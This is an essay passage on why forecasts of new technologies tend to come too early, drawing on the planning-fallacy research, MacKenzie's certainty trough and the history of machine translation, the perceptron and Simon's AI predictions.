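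The best check is probably to compare what the same people tell different audiences. Brown and Michael observe that researchers often express doubts in private while making forceful promises in public. If a company's internal schedule gives a date three years later than its press release does, the schedule is better evidence of what its managers believe. Spending is also informative. A company that expects to serve ten cities in two years should already be hiring support staff and applying for permits.

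It also helps to ask how the speaker arrived at the date. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recounts the economist Charles Manski's criticism of policy analysts who express far more certainty than their evidence allows. One practice he criticizes is choosing assumptions that produce a predetermined conclusion, which he calls conflating science and advocacy. A listener can test for this by asking what the date would be if approval took two years longer, or if the first product needed a redesign. If the date doesn't change, it probably wasn't based on assumptions about approval or design. Passing such tests is evidence only of sincerity, because a founder can believe an early date, spend heavily on it and still be wrong.

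### The certainty trough

People who work with a technology also differ in how much they trust it. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist MacKenzie (1998) examined how intimate knowledge of a technology affects confidence in it. MacKenzie argued that it is an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to be the most confident and those who know nothing about it to be fearful.

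He drew the pattern as a curve, plotting uncertainty against distance from the production of knowledge. Uncertainty starts fairly high, because people who run the tests and analyse the results know how much could have gone differently. It falls to its lowest point, the certainty trough, among people who rely on those results without producing them, such as the managers and users committed to the technology. It then rises to its highest level among people who are alienated from the technology or committed to a rival.

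MacKenzie's main example was the accuracy of American nuclear missiles. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) draws on 140 interviews with guidance and navigation specialists, air force and navy officers, and senior defence officials, including the former defence secretaries Robert McNamara and James Schlesinger. Accuracy mattered greatly to military strategy because a missile has to land much closer to its target to destroy an enemy missile in its silo than to destroy a city.

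*Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's discussion of a related article, explains how the three positions applied. The people most involved in producing knowledge about missile accuracy were often less sure of it than those who relied on their work. The strongest doubts came from supporters of bombers, which competed with missiles for military funding. One of them, Barry Goldwater, made the missiles' accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign and could point out that nobody had ever tested them rigorously.

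The reading group's author objects that the curve's horizontal axis mixes distance from the work with having a stake in it. Goldwater was further from the guidance laboratories than a missile officer was, but he also had political reasons to doubt the missiles. The same objection applies to the trough, since a programme manager is both one step away from the tests and committed to the programme's success. Because the curve is a schematic summary of several pieces of research, it can't separate the two effects.

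Confidence can also be justified. *Inventing Accuracy* traces how American missiles went from moderately accurate to accurate enough to threaten silos. The engineers' doubts may have been fair given the evidence they had at the time, but the pattern doesn't show that they predicted the missiles' eventual performance better than their managers did.

Experts in other fields show similar signs of caution. Brown and Michael found that people very close to biotechnology research were wary of the promises made for xenotransplantation and of the newer ones for stem cells, while some who were further away thought stem cells would avoid xenotransplantation's problems. *Experts’ moral views on gene drive technologies* is an interview study about genetic changes designed to spread through wild populations. The experts disagreed about whether using these changes would be right, but they agreed on how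 much was still unknown about moving from laboratory results to effects in the wild, and they saw hype as a risk. Similarly, Michie wrote in 1973 that people assume navigation and assembly are simple for robots because people do them without effort, and that experience of robotics research soon changes their minds.

Brown and Michael add that one person can occupy two positions on the curve, since a scientist may be doubtful as a researcher but certain as an entrepreneur using the same findings to attract investment. They also suggest that the trough had narrowed for xenotransplantation as its difficulties became apparent, leaving fewer people confident in it. Both observations come from what they call a small snapshot of fieldwork, so the observations are better treated as hypotheses than measurements.

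The certainty trough describes how confident people are, not how early their forecasts are. Someone can be very unsure of a forecast and still make it too early. But doubt often lengthens the expected wait, because a project can run late by far more than it can finish early. If a manager is certain that a product will take five years, and an engineer thinks five and fifteen years are equally likely, the engineer's expected wait is ten years, twice the manager's.

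If MacKenzie's pattern holds for dates, the people most likely to be overconfident would be company heads, programme managers and scientists acting as entrepreneurs, who are often the people the public hears from. The claim that the people closest to a technology judge it worst would then be too simple. This pattern agrees with Tichy's finding about business experts, but it is harder to reconcile with his finding that optimism rose with self-rated knowledge, unless many of the people who rated their knowledge highest also had a stake in the technology's success.

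An engineer's caution comes from seeing a particular system fail, so it is most useful for estimating how long that system will take to work reliably. It does less to keep engineers from underestimating the later stages, which many of them have never handled.

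## Planning from the details of one's own project

Someone with nothing to gain from an early date can still give one by working it out from a plan. Asked when a product will be ready, an engineer pictures the remaining steps, estimates how long each will take and adds up the results. The plan contains only steps the engineer can name. It allows no time for a colleague's illness or a supplier's bankruptcy, because nobody knows in advance which of many possible interruptions will happen. The engineer may remember that the last project ran late but discount that delay because it had a particular cause, such as a bad supplier, that doesn't apply to this project.

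Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, called this error the planning fallacy. They observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take even after missing many earlier schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it. Kahneman and Tversky also pointed to errors in how people combine risks. A building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, no strikes and no unusual weather. Each problem may be unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be high. With ten independent risks of 10% each, it is 65%. Planners who add a safety margin usually add too little, because they start from their original figure and stay close to it.

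Kahneman and Tversky also suggested that knowing a case in detail, or being intensely involved in it, can keep people from seeing that similar cases are relevant. Useful comparisons are especially difficult for new products, because each seems too different from the others. If they are right, the people who built a demonstration should be among the least likely to ask how long other demonstrations took to become products.

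### Five studies of students

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested these ideas on students, who have plenty of similar projects behind them.

In Study 1, the researchers telephoned 37 students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. The students' best estimate averaged 33.9 days, and their estimate if everything went as poorly as it possibly could averaged 48.6 days. They took 55.5 days on average, and fewer than half met even their worst-case date. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer.

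Study 2 tested whether students made optimistic predictions to look good. Each named a piece of coursework and a personal task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they intended to finish within a week. Students who were told that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, students were 70–74% sure of their dates, and they met about 40% of them. Coursework with a deadline was due in 12.9 days on average. Students expected to finish it in 5.9 days and took 11.0.

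In Study 3, 78 students said their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of the thoughts were about how the work would proceed and only 3% were about problems that might arise. Past experience accounted for 7%, and most of that was past success. The students then explained one occasion when they had finished late and one when a friend had. Raters judged the causes students gave for their own delays to be more temporary and more specific to the project than the causes they gave for their friends' delays, which would make their own delays seem a poor guide to the next project. However, the students chose which occasions to describe, so they may have picked delays that really were exceptional.

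Study 4 tested ways of getting people to use their past experience when making predictions. Students had one or two weeks to complete a computer exercise that took about an hour. Some first recalled when they had finished similar assignments, typically about a day before the deadline, but their predictions were as optimistic as those of students who got no prompt. The bias disappeared only in a third group, who also had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern and describe how that might happen. These students predicted later dates than the others but didn't finish significantly later.

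In Study 5, observers estimated when the unprompted students from Study 4 would finish. Each observer received information about one student, including the student's own prediction. Some observers also saw the student's plans, some saw the student's past record, and some saw both.

| Study and task | Predicted (days) | Actual (days) | Finished within the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
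| 2: Coursework | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| 2: Personal tasks | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| 3: Coursework, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| 4: Computer exercise, no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
| 4: Computer exercise, past linked to plan | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% |
| 5: Observers of the unprompted students | 8.5 | 6.8 | 68% |

On average, the students' predictions were 1.3 days too early and the observers' were 1.7 days too late. The average miss in either direction was 1.8 days for the students and 2.7 for the observers, a difference small enough to be chance. In Study 4, linking the past to the plan removed the optimistic bias but did not make the average miss any smaller. These studies are good evidence that people are too optimistic about their own tasks, but they don't show that someone further away would have given a better date.

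In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Buehler writes that the bias appears in household chores and subway construction, across cultures and personality types. *Planning Fallacy*, a blog post on this research, describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they usually did. Working in groups may make the bias worse. Jarrett (2005), in *Is your time always running out?*, reports two studies by Buehler and others in which business students were even more optimistic when they worked in a group. This matters for technology because the predicted date usually comes from a team.

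The evidence for remedies is less consistent. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) reviews experiments in which people broke a task into smaller parts or thought about obstacles. Both methods worked in some studies and failed in others, and a more detailed plan sometimes made the bias worse. Planning backwards from the finish was more successful, leading people to predict later dates in all four of the paper's own experiments. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, could not reproduce an earlier result in which students overcame the bias by listing reasons why they might do badly in an exam.

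### Kahneman's textbook

The best-known example of the planning fallacy comes from Kahneman's work. *Beware the 'inside view'* describes a team he put together in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making for Israel's education ministry. The team met every Friday for about a year and produced a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

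One member of Kahneman's team, Seymour Fox, was an expert in curriculum development. Kahneman asked him how long similar teams had taken to finish from the same stage. Fox said about 40% had never finished, and he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated their own team slightly below average. The team discussed this for a few minutes and carried on as before. The book took another eight years, by which time the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and schools never used it.

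Fox was the only person in the room who knew how the other projects had gone, but he did not connect that knowledge with his own project until somebody asked, and his first estimate had been as short as everyone else's. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, describe this as a general habit of treating each problem as unique and anchoring forecasts on plans.

The team also misjudged its own progress. Kahneman thinks that the first chapters were easier than the rest and that the team was most committed while writing them. The team later faced divorces, illnesses and difficulties with bureaucracies, which no one could have put in a schedule.

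Finishing the book took about four times as long as predicted. There is no such ratio for its use in schools, because it was never used there and nobody had been asked to forecast when it would be. Kahneman warns that the close match between Fox's range and the actual eight years was surely a fluke and should not count as evidence for the outside view. Fox was also relying on memory. The story vividly illustrates the error but is not evidence of how common it is.

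### How reasonable estimates add up to an early date

A planner can also arrive at an early date without being hopeful about any single step. Suppose that a product has to pass through five stages, one after another, and that the length of each follows a lognormal distribution. This means that the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve. Most stages then take a moderate time, and a few take very long. Let each stage have a median of one year and a log standard deviation (σ) of 1, so that about two thirds of such stages take between 0.37 and 2.7 years. The formulas for one stage are

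likeliest duration = median × e^(−σ²) = 1 × e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 years

average duration = median × e^(σ²/2) = 1 × e^(0.5) ≈ 1.65 years

| Figure used for each stage | One stage (years) | Five stages added up (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest duration | 0.37 | 1.8 |
| Median | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Average | 1.65 | 8.2 |

A planner who adds up the most likely duration of each stage will promise the product in 1.8 years, but fewer than one in a hundred such projects would finish that soon. Adding up the medians gives five years, which is still too short. Each stage is as likely to beat its median as to miss it, but a stage with a one-year median can finish at most a year early and can finish several years late, so the delays outweigh the savings. The expected total is 8.2 years, and if the stages are independent, only about a quarter of these projects would finish within five.

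The gap between the sum of the stages' most likely durations and the expected total depends heavily on how uncertain the stages are. If each stage's duration has a log standard deviation of 0.5, these are 3.9 and 5.7 years. The gap would therefore be small for a company opening its fiftieth warehouse and large for one seeking approval for a new kind of aircraft. Overlapping stages would shorten the total.

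Stages that run side by side have a different problem, because the slowest one sets the date. Suppose that a product needs three independent approvals and that each has an even chance of arriving within a year. The chance that all three arrive in that year is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or one in eight. If each outstanding approval keeps the same even chance in every following year, the company has to wait about 2.3 years before it is more likely than not to have all three. Independence matters here. If one agency's decision settled the other two, the chance of having all three within a year would be one in two.

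An outsider who added up the same figures would be just as wrong, but insiders are more exposed to the mistake because they are the ones with a list of stages. A planner close to the project can still correct it by giving a range for each stage instead of a single figure and calculating the total from the ranges. This removes the arithmetical error but doesn't account for stages that nobody thought of.

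### What expertise does to an estimate

Fox ignored what he knew about other teams, but experts can also go wrong because they know a task too well to remember how hard it is for beginners. In *The curse of expertise*, Hinds (1999) asked experts, intermediate users and novices to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. In a second study, Hinds gave people different amounts of expertise, so the result is less likely to just reflect the kind of person who becomes an expert. In both studies, people with more expertise predicted novices' times less accurately, and techniques meant to reduce their underestimation didn't help. Hinds suggests that people with intermediate experience may be the best judges of how long novices will take.

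*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* reports four experiments in which people studied trivia questions and estimated how many novices would know the answers. Their own knowledge distorted their estimates. Engineers who build a hospital system are in a similar position when they guess how quickly nurses will learn it, though learning a new system on a busy ward takes much longer than a laboratory task.

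Expertise seems to help people estimate their own work. *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration* (Roy, Christenfeld and Jones, 2012) reviews a 2004 study by Jørgensen on software development. People who were going to take part in a software project predicted its completion more accurately than people who weren't, and neither group was more inclined to underestimate. This contradicts the simple view that outsiders are better forecasters, which *Planning Fallacy* repeats when it says experienced outsiders are often much more accurate than planners.

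The findings of Hinds and Jørgensen are compatible, because one concerns predictions about beginners' work and the other concerns predictions about one's own. A programmer knows the project's code, team and unfinished parts, which an outsider has to guess at. The same programmer has no such advantage in predicting how a beginner will do, and may have forgotten what it was like to be one. Hinds's participants even remembered their own first attempts as quicker than they had been.

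Roy and colleagues also ran a direct test with 108 pairs of students, in which a coin toss decided who would do a task and who would watch. The task was either counting out 250 sheets of paper or finding the spelling mistakes in a one-page story. Both members of the pair tended to predict too short a time for the counting and too long a time for the spelling, and the person doing the task was no more biased than the person watching. The doers were better at predicting whether they would be fast or slow compared with others. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the actual times, against −0.06 for the observers, which is no useful relationship.

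Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast with the observers in Study 5. Counting paper took about seven minutes, with no chance to put it off or do something else. Buehler's students had a week or two to find an hour for the computer exercise. Wiese and colleagues distinguish the time someone spends working on a task from the date they finish it, which also depends on interruptions, competing work and procrastination. People underestimate the finishing date more than the working time. An engineer can therefore be right that a product needs six more months of work and still be wrong by years about when it will be ready.

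### Wrong plans or wrong memories

In the planning fallacy, people have useful memories but fail to apply them. In a 2005 review, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed instead that people do consult their memories, but the memories are wrong. Someone who remembers a ten-week project as a seven-week one will predict seven weeks for the next, even after thinking carefully about the past.

If that is correct, people should make the same errors when they remember how long a task took as when they predict how long it will take. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, found this for tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes. People overestimated tasks of less than two minutes and underestimated long ones, both in memory and in prediction. Thomas, Newstead and Handley, in *Exploring the time prediction process*, found that people consistently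 overestimated how long they would need for a simple puzzle, and that those with some experience of the task predicted more accurately. People therefore don't always underestimate how long a task will take, and familiarity with the task doesn't always make underestimation worse.

The most useful evidence comes from experiments that corrected people's memories. *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008) reports three experiments in which people predicted a task's duration more accurately after learning how long it had really taken. In the third, the researchers gave participants the average time that others had needed. This information helped more than the prompts in Buehler's Study 4, which removed the bias but left the average size of the errors unchanged, perhaps because those students had only their own memories to rely on.

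The two explanations are compatible, and the 2005 paper describes memory bias's "coexistence with the planning fallacy". Buehler's students knew that they usually finished a day before the deadline and still predicted an earlier date, which wrong memories alone can't easily explain. The memory account is more relevant to firms that have launched products before. Their managers may sincerely recall that the last launch took two years when it took three. Jørgensen and other researchers found that people who estimate software projects rarely know how long earlier ones took.

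### From one's own task to other people's work

Nearly all the experiments involve a task that one person can finish. Deployment depends on regulators, suppliers, customers and the customers' staff, so the results apply to it only in part.

Findings about how people plan their own projects apply best to deployment when an insider's plan includes the later stages. A company that intends to run a service itself, as Amazon did with its drones, will probably have a schedule in which approval and production follow the engineering. The planner may then treat the regulator's decision as another step in the company's project and give it only the time it would take if all went well. Bezos did allow for the aviation authority, but a planner can include a stage without allowing for everything that could delay it.

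If a journalist asks an engineer when a technology will "arrive", the engineer may give the date the engineering should be finished, because only that part has a plan. Readers may then mistake that date for a forecast of when the technology will be in everyday use.

The analogy is weaker where insiders know that the work belongs to someone else, because they are then observers. Buehler's observers expected delays that the students themselves didn't. If insiders behaved like those observers, they would be too cautious about customers and regulators. But Tichy thought that specialists were too hopeful about these later stages, which the planning fallacy alone can't explain. Hinds's result comes closer to explaining this, because it concerns experts who underestimate how long other people will take, but it covers only the time needed for a task, not the time an organisation spends deciding whether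 to adopt a technology.

Another difficulty is that the planning fallacy requires people to disregard earlier delays they know about. A student has handed in dozens of essays, but a founder may never have brought a product to market, and so has no past delays of their own to disregard. If the founder also knows nothing about other companies' launches, an early date results from ignorance, and telling them to think about the past won't help. Forecasting from a reference class would supply the missing information, if the founder can find suitable cases.

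We also can't use the student studies to work out how much to add to an insider's date. When students weren't prompted to use their past experience, they took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as they predicted. The ratio for Bezos's forecast was about 2.7, and his forecast covered years instead of days. Students also had deadlines, which strongly influenced when they finished, whereas a new technology usually has no enforceable deadline.

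Large projects are closer in scale to a deployment, but their delays also have causes other than the planning fallacy. Buehler and colleagues mention Montreal's Olympic stadium, whose mayor announced in 1969 that it would have the first retractable stadium roof in time for the 1976 Games. The roof was not in place until 1989, after economic problems, strikes and construction delays. They point out that supporters of such projects may deliberately give optimistic figures to win political approval, and that new technology can turn out to be more complex than its advocates expected. The 13-year delay therefore doesn't show how much of the error came from the planning fallacy.

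An insider's date can be informative even if it is too early. The thesis students finished three weeks later than they predicted on average, but their predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with their actual finishing times, so those who expected to take longer usually did. If the same is true of engineers, they are more reliable about which of two products will be finished first than about when either will be finished. Their ranking depends on knowing how much work is left, so it should become less reliable as more of that work passes to people they have never met.

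## Treating a first success as a measure of the distance left

Someone who has just watched a machine do a task for the first time may assume that the remaining steps will be like the one that worked. The philosopher and mathematician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this the fallacy of the first step. It differs from the planner's mistake of underestimating the steps on a list. Bar-Hillel observed that the step from no result to a bad one is usually much smaller than the step from a bad result to a good one. Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised the founders of AI research, later compared the fallacy to climbing a hill and concluding that one will reach the sky by carrying on.

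People who make this mistake correctly see that a system now handles some cases. They treat those cases as a share of the whole task and assume that the rest will take proportional effort. This works only if the unsolved problems resemble the solved ones. If the unsolved problems need a method that nobody has found, the first success is almost no evidence of when deployment will happen. Even if the same method keeps working, each further gain may take much more effort than the last. In that case, people are right to expect progress, but the date they predict is far too early.

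In engineering, a first success is often a good guide to how much work is left. Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* gives the examples of refining a rocket for more thrust and strengthening a bridge for a heavier load. The same physics governs the original and improved designs, so engineers can calculate much of what will change. In the 1950s, forecasters who extrapolated from an early success in AI rarely had a comparable reason to think the method would work on harder problems.

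### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and a computer printed them in English. The *New York Times* and other newspapers put the story on their front pages. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructs how the system worked. Its program had six rules, and its dictionary had 250 entries, counting stems and endings separately. The dictionary contained only the words needed for just over 60 sentences, which the team from IBM and Georgetown University had chosen. Most of the sentences were short statements about organic chemistry, such as one about making starch from potatoes, and about a dozen were on general subjects.

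Each Russian entry had at most two English equivalents and a few code numbers. A code made the program check the neighbouring item for another code, then pick one of the two equivalents or swap the order of two words. The stem *ugl-*, for instance, can mean "coal" or "angle". The program checked the ending, found a code attached to *-a*, and printed "angle".

This rule reflects a real feature of Russian, but others worked only for the chosen sentences. The program could translate one verb as "appears" or "constitutes", and the team had coded the name Vladimir so that the program used "appears" after it. That worked for the chosen sentence, in which Vladimir appears for work late in the morning. But the same verb can also mean "is", so the program would have started its translation of the Russian for "Vladimir is the director" with "Vladimir appears". The chosen sentences included no negatives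 or questions, and none had more than one clause.

Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But he forecast that electronic translation in important fields of several languages might well be an accomplished fact in "five, perhaps three, years". He also guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, and Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported a similar estimate for scientific and technical literature. That would be 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with only about 17 times its rules, which could be right only if most new words behaved like the old ones.

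Garvin (1967), the linguist who devised the rules, explained in *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954* that when a correct choice needed a rule the program lacked, the team put a translation that suited the test sentences into the dictionary. He wrote that they assumed they could add rules for the remaining cases later without invalidating the first six rules.

They never found out, because they soon gave up on those rules. The demonstration brought Georgetown money from the Central Intelligence Agency, about $400,000 over three years at first and nearly $1.5 million later. Dostert used it to set up a project of more than 20 researchers, who examined the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it. Hutchins thinks attracting funds was probably a much more important aim for Dostert than testing a method, so Dostert's forecast may have been partly a promise made to win support.

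A Soviet team that had read about the demonstration built its own small system by 1956, with a dictionary of 952 English words. The dictionary recorded whether each word was a noun, a verb or an adjective, which the Georgetown dictionary did not, and the team could extend it to new subjects. Someone comparing only the printed translations would probably have missed this difference.

### A critic from inside the field

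Bar-Hillel knew the field as well as anyone. In 1951 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had given him the first research post in machine translation, and he had organised the field's first conference. But he had never written a translation program, so he had no system of his own to defend. He was therefore near the doubtful end of MacKenzie's curve, because he was close to the production of knowledge but not committed to a product.

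Bar-Hillel visited nearly all the American machine translation research centres in late 1958. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were by then working on machine translation full time. Early progress had made many of them feel that a working system was close. He argued that they had solved a large number of problems, but that these were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

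Bar-Hillel's best-known example comes from an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). A boy called John is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know that "pen" here means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. The grammar and the neighbouring words don't show which meaning is intended. A program would need to know the relative sizes of things, and Bar-Hillel thought the number of such facts was in effect unlimited.

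The appendix also shows how a count of progress can mislead. Take a Russian sentence of 20 words with tens of thousands of possible English versions, and suppose that a program settles 16 of the words and leaves three possible meanings for each of the other four. The number of versions left is

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

The program has eliminated over 99% of the versions and settled 80% of the words. But a version picked at random from those left has only a 1 in 81 chance of being right, and the four remaining words are the ones the rules could not settle. Bar-Hillel thought the last 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%. He used earlier researchers' term, the "80% fallacy", for the kind of reasoning that might lead a team that took four years to settle the first 80% to expect to need only one more.

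He overreached in two places. He wrote that no existing or imaginable program could interpret the sentence about the pen, but today's language models routinely handle such sentences. Although he was the field's leading critic, he also expected that a goal he considered modest, commercial translation by a machine and a human editor, could soon become practical. When Georgetown tried this in 1962, the edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones.

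### The ALPAC report

The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) wrote the report on Georgetown's edited translations. The US agencies funding the research had set up the committee to judge its prospects. ALPAC (1966) defined machine translation as turning source text into useful target text without human help. It concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text in that sense, and that none was in immediate prospect.

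In the committee's test results, readers of unedited machine translations in physics were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. In the earth sciences the figures were 16%, 21% and 25%. Translators at a German military agency got more help from a much simpler use of computers. Those using ordinary dictionaries needed on average 66% more time than those who had a computer-made glossary of the text's technical terms.

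ALPAC printed the 1954 sentences beside recent output to show that the older ones were more readable. A system derived from Georgetown's had turned the guinea pigs in an article on space biology into "maritime piglets". The committee was right to call the early results "deceptively encouraging", but its comparison was unfair. Hutchins objects that the team had built the 1954 system for those sentences, while the later systems had to translate text that nobody had written for them. Like the optimists, the committee had used the demonstration to measure progress, so the harder test made the later systems look worse.

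### How translation reached the public

Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. Work continued elsewhere, and a few narrow systems succeeded. Starting in 1977, a Canadian system translated weather forecasts, whose vocabulary and sentence patterns hardly vary. In December 1997, AltaVista's Babel Fish made free translation available to anyone with a web browser, though it still used hand-written rules. The founder of the company that supplied it had worked at Georgetown, but not with the 1954 rules.

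Instead of writing translation rules, researchers began having programs estimate which phrases correspond to which, using millions of sentences already translated by people. Prószéky, in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report*, dates this change to the 1990s, when large collections of text became available. Google opened a service of this type in 2006, and ten years later said that more than 500 million people used it. In 2016 it began to replace phrase statistics with neural networks, which learn the whole mapping from examples. Although Bar-Hillel had considered statistics overrated, his claim that only machines able to learn would ever translate consistently well held up.

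Most of this use did not require solving the problem he had posed. His argument was about translation as good as a qualified person's, and he accepted that many purposes needed less. Someone reading a foreign website usually wants only the gist. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) cites a 2024 report on an annual comparison of systems that still described machine translation as "not solved yet" in its title.

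The size of Dostert's error therefore depends on what counts as success. He predicted three to five years, but the wait was 23 years for translated weather forecasts and almost 44 for a public web service. Some of the delay came from the loss of funding after 1966, which was partly due to the expectations he had raised, so technical difficulty doesn't explain all of it.

### The perceptron and Simon's forecasts

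In July 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, a learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In the demonstration, a computer simulating the perceptron learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about 50 attempts. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected such a machine eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. A first version able to read and write was due in about a year.

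A simple perceptron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by an adjustable weight, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose that it has to answer "yes" when exactly one of two lights is on. Each weight must then exceed the threshold on its own, but their sum must not:

w₁ > t, w₂ > t, w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

With both lights off, the total is zero and the answer must be "no", so t can't be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the conditions contradict each other. Training cannot remove this limit. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book analyzing what such machines could not compute.

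Networks with several layers don't have this limit, and after researchers found effective ways to train them, banks used them in the 1990s to read handwritten cheques. Their much larger descendants now recognise faces, write, translate speech and control walking robots. Nobody has established that any of them is conscious. The perceptron was an early step towards most of what the Navy listed, but the rest took several decades and required methods that Rosenblatt didn't have.

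Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would prove an important new theorem. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be technically capable of doing any work a person can do.

| Forecast | Expected wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Ratio |
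|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: translation in important fields | 3–5 | 23 (weather forecasts) or 44 (public web service) | 6 or 11 |
| Simon, 1957: chess champion | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Simon, 1957: important new theorem | 10 | 39 or up to 69 | 4–7 |
| Simon, 1960: any work a person can do | 20 | 66 so far | At least 3.3 |

The range for the theorem depends on what counts as "important". In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but few people outside the subject had heard of it. By 2026 AI had proved indisputably important theorems, so older books that describe Simon's forecast as a fantasy are out of date. All three of his forecasts were about capability and didn't include the additional time before anyone would use it.

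Dreyfus thought chess was another first step that led nowhere. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that game-playing programs had succeeded early on games, or parts of games, where a machine could count out the possible moves. He expected them to fail where the possibilities multiplied too fast and a player needed a sense of the whole position. But faster computers could count out far more moves. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it was examining around 200 million positions a second. Search did lead to the goal, and Simon had misjudged how far away it was.

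Dreyfus's treatment of translation had a similar weakness. He explained well why progress had stopped: understanding a sentence often depends on the situation and on unstated goals. But he found it hard to see how learning could overcome this difficulty, as it eventually did. Treating one's failure to imagine a method as evidence that none exists is the opposite of the first-step fallacy. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked an argument that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots now do.

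### Why one success looks like many

We can usually judge people's abilities from small samples. A person who can translate a Russian sentence about international understanding into English can almost certainly translate the next sentence in the newspaper, because nobody learns to translate only one sentence. People who saw a machine print the same translation naturally assumed it had the same general ability. One reporter wrote in 1954 that the machine would eventually pick the right meanings in a sentence about a woman who taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework. Hutchins found no evidence that Dostert or Garvin made this prediction.

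Experts made a subtler version of the mistake. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, argued that the meaning of an ambiguous word becomes clear if one can see enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, who use their knowledge of the world as they read. By "one", Weaver meant a person, but he then applied the conclusion to a computer.

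In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell counts the first-step fallacy among four assumptions behind repeated overconfidence about AI. Another is that what people find easy will be easy for machines. A third comes from naming programs and tests after human abilities, such as "reading" or "understanding", which suggests that a system with a high score has the named ability. The fourth is that intelligence is all in the brain and does not need a body. The first three all encourage people to judge the range of a machine's abilities by a human standard.

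Selecting the examples makes this error worse. The 1954 team chose sentences that its system could translate, and newspapers preferred the general ones to those about chemistry, because readers could judge the general ones. But the general sentences depended most on specially written entries, while the chemistry rules would have covered at least some new sentences of the same pattern. The public therefore saw the least representative examples from a sample that was already selected for success. Early rides in self-driving cars invited the same error, because the companies had picked the routes.

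Insiders were better placed to judge the demonstration, since they had done the selecting. Garvin knew which translations he had fitted to the sentences, and Dostert called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. If they believed the forecast, they underrated the remaining work because they assumed the missing rules would be like the existing ones.

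### First steps that led all the way

Dostert's comparison also provides the best reply to Bar-Hillel. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds. Anyone who concluded from it that aeroplanes would soon do much better was right, because less than two years later the brothers were staying in the air for more than half an hour. Nearly every successful technology had a weak first demonstration, so a weak one alone can't show that a method is a dead end.

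Language models are the most important recent example. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers train it with more computation, roughly according to

error ∝ computation^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation cuts the error by about 11%. The pattern held over several orders of magnitude, and GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI described in 2020, fit it closely. People who extrapolated the trend made much better predictions than the many critics who expected the gains to run out before the models could do anything that required reasoning. The models' later work in programming and mathematics shows this.

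This inference differed from Dostert's because it was based on a series of models of different sizes, built the same way and measured on the same scale. But the formula forecasts a model's error in predicting text. It doesn't forecast when a model will be able to do a certain job, or how soon an employer will let it.

### Evidence available at the time

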